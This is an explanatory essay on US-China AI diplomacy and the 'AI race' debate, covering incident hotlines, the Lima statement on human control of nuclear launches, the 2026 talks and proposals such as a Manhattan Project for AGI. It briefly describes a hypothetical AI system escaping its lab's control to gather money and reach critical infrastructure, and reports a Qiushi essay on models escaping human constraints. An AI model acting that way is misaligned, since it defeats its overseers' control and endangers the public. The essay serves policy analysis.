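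Singer worried most that the two countries would "sleepwalk" into a conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, as Europe's leaders had in 1914 though none of them wanted a general war. People in Britain and elsewhere had called for ending dialogue with China, which would make misunderstandings more likely. Singer also pointed out that hawks sometimes make unexpected deals, as Richard Nixon did by going to China, and thought Donald Trump "could go either way" on AI safety.

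Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology discussed on Lawfare Daily what Chinese military specialists write about AI in their own journals. The specialists expected AI to be central to future wars, but many doubted that China's forces had the data, networks and testing to rely on it, and some feared it could accidentally escalate a crisis. A military that distrusts its own AI has reasons to keep people in charge, whatever it thinks of an American proposal, although journal articles are a poor guide to secret nuclear plans.

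### A hotline for AI accidents

Less than three weeks after the Geneva talks, Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, proposed a hotline between the two governments in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). The hotline would let them talk once an accident had happened, whereas most safety measures try to prevent accidents. They could set it up without settling what each was allowed to build.

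Ruhl gives two examples of what might prompt a call. In one, an American drone loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that a leading AI lab in a third country has lost control of a system that is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to respond together.

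The model comes from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its cables through Western Union, whose messenger collected them. The ambassador later recalled hoping that the messenger wouldn't stop on the way. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. In 1971 they agreed to use it to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and planned missile launches. Ruhl suggested that an AI version could include notice of major training runs or new military systems that use AI.

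It is less clear who would answer the call. The US and China already had a hotline between their capitals, set up in 1998, and a military hotline from 2008, and Ruhl thought they could either use these or build a new one. In 2020 American officials reportedly used the military hotline to assure their Chinese counterparts that the US was not planning a surprise attack. But logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a later proposal, found the existing hotlines lacking in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. If thieves steal a powerful model's weights, for example, the American caller needs to reach someone in Beijing who understands what that means.

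Ruhl also admitted that China had a history of not answering hotline calls, most recently when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Ruhl saw this as a reason to practise using hotlines more. It could equally be a reason to expect little from a new one, since Chinese leaders may stay silent deliberately while they decide what to say. A drone accident is the easier case, because the country that lost the drone wants the other to know it was an accident, but a government whose own lab had lost control of a model might prefer to keep quiet and hope to fix it.

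### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

On 16 November 2024, at Biden's last meeting as president with Xi, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase too vague to rule anything out.

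The Lima statement covers only the "decision" to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves each side free to use AI to detect an attack, choose targets or advise leaders. The 2022 American promise was broader, covering all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The Lima statement is a political statement rather than a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other.

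Suppose an AI system monitors satellite data for missile launches. It detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 days. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. These figures are invented, but they show the problem. Over a million days we'd expect about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so when the alarm sounds:

1 ÷ (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

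The alarm is almost certainly false, even though the system rarely makes mistakes. The president may have only minutes before the missiles would arrive, and a second AI system, using the same data, recommends launching before then. The president orders a launch. A software error has started a war, but nobody has broken the Lima statement, because a human made the decision.

Something similar happened without AI in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more. A person in this position helps only if they have time and some reason to doubt the machine. This matters in practice for China, because the Pentagon has reported that Beijing is building the ability to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land.

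Biden officials, including Sullivan, valued the statement as the first of its kind between the two countries. It gave later negotiators an agreed sentence to build on. Either country would also be embarrassed to be caught automating a launch decision, though the embarrassment would not matter much in a war.

The 2024 statement probably changed China's public position more than its plans. China may never have meant to let a machine launch its missiles, given how little some of its own specialists trusted military AI, but in 2023 it had been unwilling to say so jointly with the US. The US plainly announced only what it already intended to do, since it had made a broader promise two years earlier. China's change is a modest gain, because a government that has said something publicly is easier to question about it later.

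The 2023 article's forecast was fairly accurate. The two leaders agreed on a statement within about a year and without a crisis, which is sooner than "a while" suggests. But they did so by narrowing the subject from nuclear command and control as a whole to the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed on the rest, and a binding agreement looks as distant as the article predicted. The reactive-devaluation argument was less accurate, because Washington was still the side pressing for human control and China accepted it anyway. The narrower wording may have helped, as may a year of private conversations between Sullivan and Wang.

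### The talks of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials defended the talks as a source of information about China's progress and weak points. That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

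The first session took place in the US in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that it took place during the two countries' eighth round of trade talks. The ministry calls it the first without counting the Geneva talks, which belonged to a different process. Economic officials now represent both sides, which fixes the mismatch of 2024, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks for the Americans. But trade officials don't command nuclear forces, and the AI talks could easily stop if the trade talks break down.

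Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body instead. They cite as a precedent a US-China agreement under which military officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they happen regularly, keep to a narrow subject and are of some use to both sides.

At the trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion, as Ruhl had suggested in 2024. Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up the system and hold another round of the dialogue in November.

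The US and China use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House said the leaders had settled on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The official Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

The channel is close to what Ruhl proposed, but the governments have announced only that they will have one. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The best indication of what China wanted is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Citing people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side,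 it said the November round might define a "major risk" and settle which incidents each country had to report. It also called for rules on how quickly to report, what information to share and what should happen if a country failed to do so. The rules on failure to report would be the hardest to agree on, but without them the arrangement depends on each government voluntarily reporting incidents at its own companies.

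Bessent's expectations were similar but looser. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go far beyond the Lima statement because it would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But in the same interview Bessent also said the agreement applied to "major" military actions, which is a much smaller promise. A swarm of drones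 choosing its own targets might violate the first version but not the second.

The Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a call from Xi, not an agreement between the two leaders. Until China confirms more, the Lima sentence remains the firmer commitment because both governments published it.

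It is also unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. Abiri wanted the two governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

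## Is there an AI race with China, and should the US run it?

Trump's reluctance to add guardrails reflects a belief, common in both American parties, that the US and China are racing to build the most powerful AI and that whatever slows American companies helps China. The boldest proposal based on this belief came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan, 12-member body that can recommend laws to Congress but cannot make them.

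### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its annual report, urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The program would work through multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before anyone else's. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

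Its main reason was first-mover advantage. The chapter predicted that a country with a lead in certain technologies would shift the balance of power and benefit from it for decades. Two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, explained their thinking to Axios (2025) two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Kuiken wanted the US to assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had moved ahead. This is a reasonable precaution, but no evidence could count against it, because finding no Chinese programme would still be consistent with a future surprise.

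Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken accepted that there were risks and added, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That answer is about who should own AGI, and it doesn't help if nobody can control it.

The argument for such a programme holds only if some level of AI would settle the contest, whoever reaches that level first would keep the lead, China is trying to reach it too, and safety rules would slow the US enough to matter.

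### What China seems to want

Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day as the commission's report, pointed out that the report's 793 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always where the commission recommended that the US race to build it. The report also referred to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and called OpenAI a model. More seriously, it defined AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people and as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so Congress couldn't have told when the programme had succeeded.

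American hawks often cite China's 2017 AI plan, which aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry. Obsolete puts that at about $190 billion, less than the $224 billion in one market forecast for the American industry that year. The plan looks like ordinary industrial policy, but it dates from 2017 and is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders have wanted since ChatGPT was released.

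In a more recent report, Steve Hsu, a physicist who had long predicted that China would overtake the West, said there was no Chinese Manhattan Project for AI. He had met Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024, and said people there expected to copy whatever the Americans achieved and sell it more cheaply. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, relayed Hsu's report in a comment that Obsolete reprinted.

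Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, compared American and Chinese AI strategies in Frazier, Xu and Patja's *Kevin Xu on the State of the AI Arms Race* (2024). Washington was courting companies with closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to keep the technology from China, while Chinese companies were giving their model weights away. Chinese companies had used open-source software since the early 2000s to catch up without paying American suppliers, and around 2020 the industry ministry set a goal of two or three globally recognised open-source projects by 2025. Xu guessed that China also saw free technology as a way to gain influence abroad.

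Xu thought China was 12 to 18 months behind and that its rules held it back, because even a small chatbot update had to go through the regulator. Xu believed ChatGPT could never have launched there. R1 came out within six weeks and made the estimated gap look too long, though Xu had said in the same interview that DeepSeek and Alibaba were already close to matching o1. Xu also complained that Washington put too much effort into denying China chips and too little into making its own, while Intel struggled.

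Later American accounts mostly describe a contest over factories and customers. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper, distinguishes what China calls "general AI", which is meant to raise industrial productivity, from AGI, which is meant to rival human thought. Manufacturers use AI, collect data from it and improve their systems with that data. Open models make this cheaper because they need less computing power. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different direction to both constraints on its companies and Beijing's priorities. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a House committee that China was a fast follower, short of capital, talent and chips, with ambitions beyond its abilities.

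Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng has said in interviews that it is DeepSeek's goal. The state's intentions are harder to read. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, ran an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Officials who believe the essay have a reason to go slowly, but it could also persuade them that AGI is possible and that they should try to build it before the US does.

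There is strong evidence that China is a capable follower in AI, but little evidence that its government is leading a rush to build AGI. A follower can still overtake the leader, but the US would not need a wartime programme to beat a rival that was waiting to copy it.

### An Apollo programme instead

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted that the US might want a huge national programme but thought the commission had picked the wrong model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They preferred the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian.

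The Manhattan Project had a single product, but they argued that AGI would be useful in almost every field, and that a country would therefore gain most by getting its schools, hospitals and businesses to use it. Secrecy would hinder this because people don't adopt technology they distrust. They compared AI with nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the US in 70 years but is still associated with bombs and radiation. They also warned that a Manhattan Project would draw the US into a contest to build, which China might win. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding power generation five times as fast as the US.

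Their programme would pay for AI education and for local offices to help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices do for farmers. It would also fund safety research, power plants, shared data and technical approaches that companies neglect. They would pair it with careful diplomacy with China to try to keep it from looking like a military threat.

Chessen and Martell put the cost of both historical programmes at about 0.4% of GDP a year, "equivalent to $100 billion today". That share is the peak, which each programme reached only in its most expensive year. With US GDP at about $30 trillion in 2025:

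0.4% × $30 trillion = $120 billion

Their figure is therefore a little low, but the comparison with private spending matters more. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres and the equipment in them. Chessen and Martell thought that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027. Unlike Apollo, a government programme of this size would not dwarf what companies do. It would make the most difference where companies have little reason to spend, such as on safety research or help for small firms, both already in the plan.

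Chessen and Martell's plan keeps part of the race premise. They reject the idea that whoever builds AGI first wins, calling it "dangerous and misguided" to treat AGI as a wonder weapon. But they also call AGI a strategic imperative for American leadership, and they want the US to lead in both inventing and using it. Apollo is an awkward symbol for a project meant to calm a rival, because the US ran it to beat the Soviet Union and its guidance and propulsion technology had military uses. Beijing would probably judge an American AGI programme by what the Pentagon could do with it.

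### Governing AI through chips

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI and previously at OpenAI, suggested a different use for the American lead. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civilian nuclear technology under international controls.

Countries that joined would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with poorer members, and keep dangerous systems away from countries outside the agreement. To find the developers that matter, each government would monitor the companies using the most computing power. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would not cover models that had none. International experts and other members would check that governments were enforcing the rules. A country that broke the rules could lose access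 to advanced chips, while one that followed them might get subsidised models, local data centres or cash.

O'Keefe chose chips because they are physical. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but chips depend on very few suppliers. Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja's *Cullen O’Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (2024) describes how concentrated the supply chain is. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of those chips. The US and its democratic allies capture roughly 90% of the value of the whole chain.

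O'Keefe acknowledged the problems. Uranium has two main uses, while chips also run phones and games consoles, so limits on chips intrude much more on ordinary life. Nobody yet knows how to check reliably what a data centre is doing. A country could take the shared technology and leave. Governments might also be lenient with their own leading companies, and even more lenient with AI they were building themselves, so a Manhattan Project would make this problem much worse.

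Chips for Peace depends on a lasting American lead, even though its purpose is to restrain the competition. O'Keefe warned that China would badly weaken the scheme if it built its own supply chain and stayed outside. The size of the future lead is uncertain. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects that with strictly enforced US controls and slow growth in China's chip production, computing capacity in the US would be 17 times what Chinese companies could use in 2030. If production grew quickly, it would be five times. Much of the scheme's leverage therefore depends on how fast China's chip production grows, which Washington can hinder but not control.

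Washington has also used that leverage for other things. It allowed sales of H20 and H200 chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, with no safety conditions on the models Chinese companies would train. It also couldn't easily ask other countries to match its domestic safety rules after removing some of them.

### Arbel and Tokson's case against racing

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reject the idea that a better programme could fix the race. They first argue that the race has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but AI keeps improving, and weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them. To win for good, they argue, the US would have to use a temporary lead to conquer China or permanently stop its research. Gwern similarly asked in 2024 what the US would do with the extra year if it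 reached AGI a year before China.

Arbel and Tokson then argue that speeding up helps rivals, because knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept o1's methods secret, but releasing it proved that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek had its own four months later. Rivals also gain knowledge through distillation and spying.

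These examples show that leads are short. They don't show that going faster is useless. Suppose a rival copies every American advance after four months, and American models improve by 10 points a month on some scale. The rival is then 40 points behind:

10 × 4 = 40

If the US doubles its pace to 20 points a month and the rival still needs four months to copy its advances, the gap doubles to 80. The faster pace might also help the rival copy sooner, but the gap would fall below the original 40 only if copying took less than two months. The lag between o1 and R1 was four months, and estimates for 2026 range from about two months to ten depending on the test, so there is no clear sign that the lag has fallen sharply. A lead of a few months may still not be worth much, depending on what a country can do in that time, which is Gwern's question.

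The long leads of ASML in lithography and the US in stealth aircraft seem to contradict the claim about leaks. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads depend on factories, huge investment and skills that engineers learn only through practice, while AI advances spread through papers, public interfaces and researchers who change jobs. They are right about algorithms, but AI also runs on chips printed by ASML's machines, so part of the American lead is durable. Arbel and Tokson partly concede this when they write that a lasting lead would come from chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity.

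The possibility of AI that improves AI is harder for them to answer. If a leading model could design a better successor, and so on, a small head start might become enormous. They expect diminishing returns, with chips and electricity limiting progress. Unless growth was exponential, they say, rivals would soon catch up once their own systems also began designing better successors.

The last step doesn't follow, because a rival that starts the same process six months later stays six months behind unless something slows the leader. A chip shortage might do that, but the US has more chips than China. China has the advantage in electricity, though a smaller one than Arbel and Tokson claim. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly a third of the US total, but they write that it added more than the entire US grid has.

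The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether a lead in AI would last. Rhodium Group notes that AI companies have used AI for years to write code and optimise chip operations, and that models building their successors without human help is "not yet possible but may be nearing". It leaves open how large an advantage this would bring. Arbel and Tokson's view that leads are temporary fits what has happened so far, while people still direct the research, but it may not hold once they stop.

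Their economic argument is stronger. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which protects the market leader. A chatbot gains much less from having more users, and customers can switch when a rival is cheaper or better. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, still worries about lock-in. It calls the release of open weights a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence, and compares it with the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American phone networks. Replacing a model can take real work, especially if nobody has recorded where a company uses it, but it rarely requires replacing physical equipment.

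Arbel and Tokson care most about safety, because racing rewards companies for skipping tests and armies for handing decisions to machines. They quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "alignment" means that an AI system does what people intend. The quote shows a senior official putting speed ahead of safety in the name of the race. It is harder to show that the race caused this, since an administration that dislikes regulation might have done the same anyway. China's experience is some evidence against the premise that rules make a country fall behind. Its chatbot makers have to pass official tests before launch and have stayed within months of the Americans. But those tests mainly check for forbidden political content, so we can't infer from them how much serious safety testing would slow developers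 down.

Arbel and Tokson also think talk of a race can create one. Each side sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma. If one country seemed close to a weapon that could cancel out its rival's defences, the rival might strike first. Xu was less worried and thought competition had been mostly good for the US, because the demand for power had revived interest in nuclear energy. Xu also pointed to the Lima statement, which the two governments agreed on during their rivalry.

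By late 2026, supporters of keeping a US lead had an argument that Arbel and Tokson hadn't addressed. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many technology hawks say AI able to build its own successors would be dangerous enough to justify limiting the speed of development, and that the US can accept such limits only if it also slows China. A lead would then give the US time to be cautious. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter controls on Chinese rivals, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument does depend on a government that would use the extra time to slow down.

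### What Washington did

The Trump administration adopted the language of a race but not the commission's programme. In January 2025 it rescinded Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Its AI Action Plan, published that July under the title "Winning the Race", began with the statement that the US was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for cutting red tape and other barriers to innovation, leaving companies to develop AI.

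The nearest thing to a Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI could speed up research. The mission is closer to Chessen and Martell's idea of useful applications than to a rush to build AGI, but it is much narrower than what they propose. An executive order also can't provide new money by itself.

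The USCC also turned to other priorities. Its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) had no chapter on AI, and its top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) included a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. By then, Schriver and Kuiken were the commission's chair and vice chair.

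Radio Free Asia's summary of the 2026 recommendations mentions no AGI programme. The commission now wanted independent security checks and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models used in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. It also wanted companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the US needed.

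Members of Congress from both parties said at a June 2026 hearing that the US must keep its lead in AI, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). But some proposals now combine competition with cooperation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended building more data centres and power plants to sustain American leadership. In the same report, it urged the government to use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways for each side to check that the other was following them.
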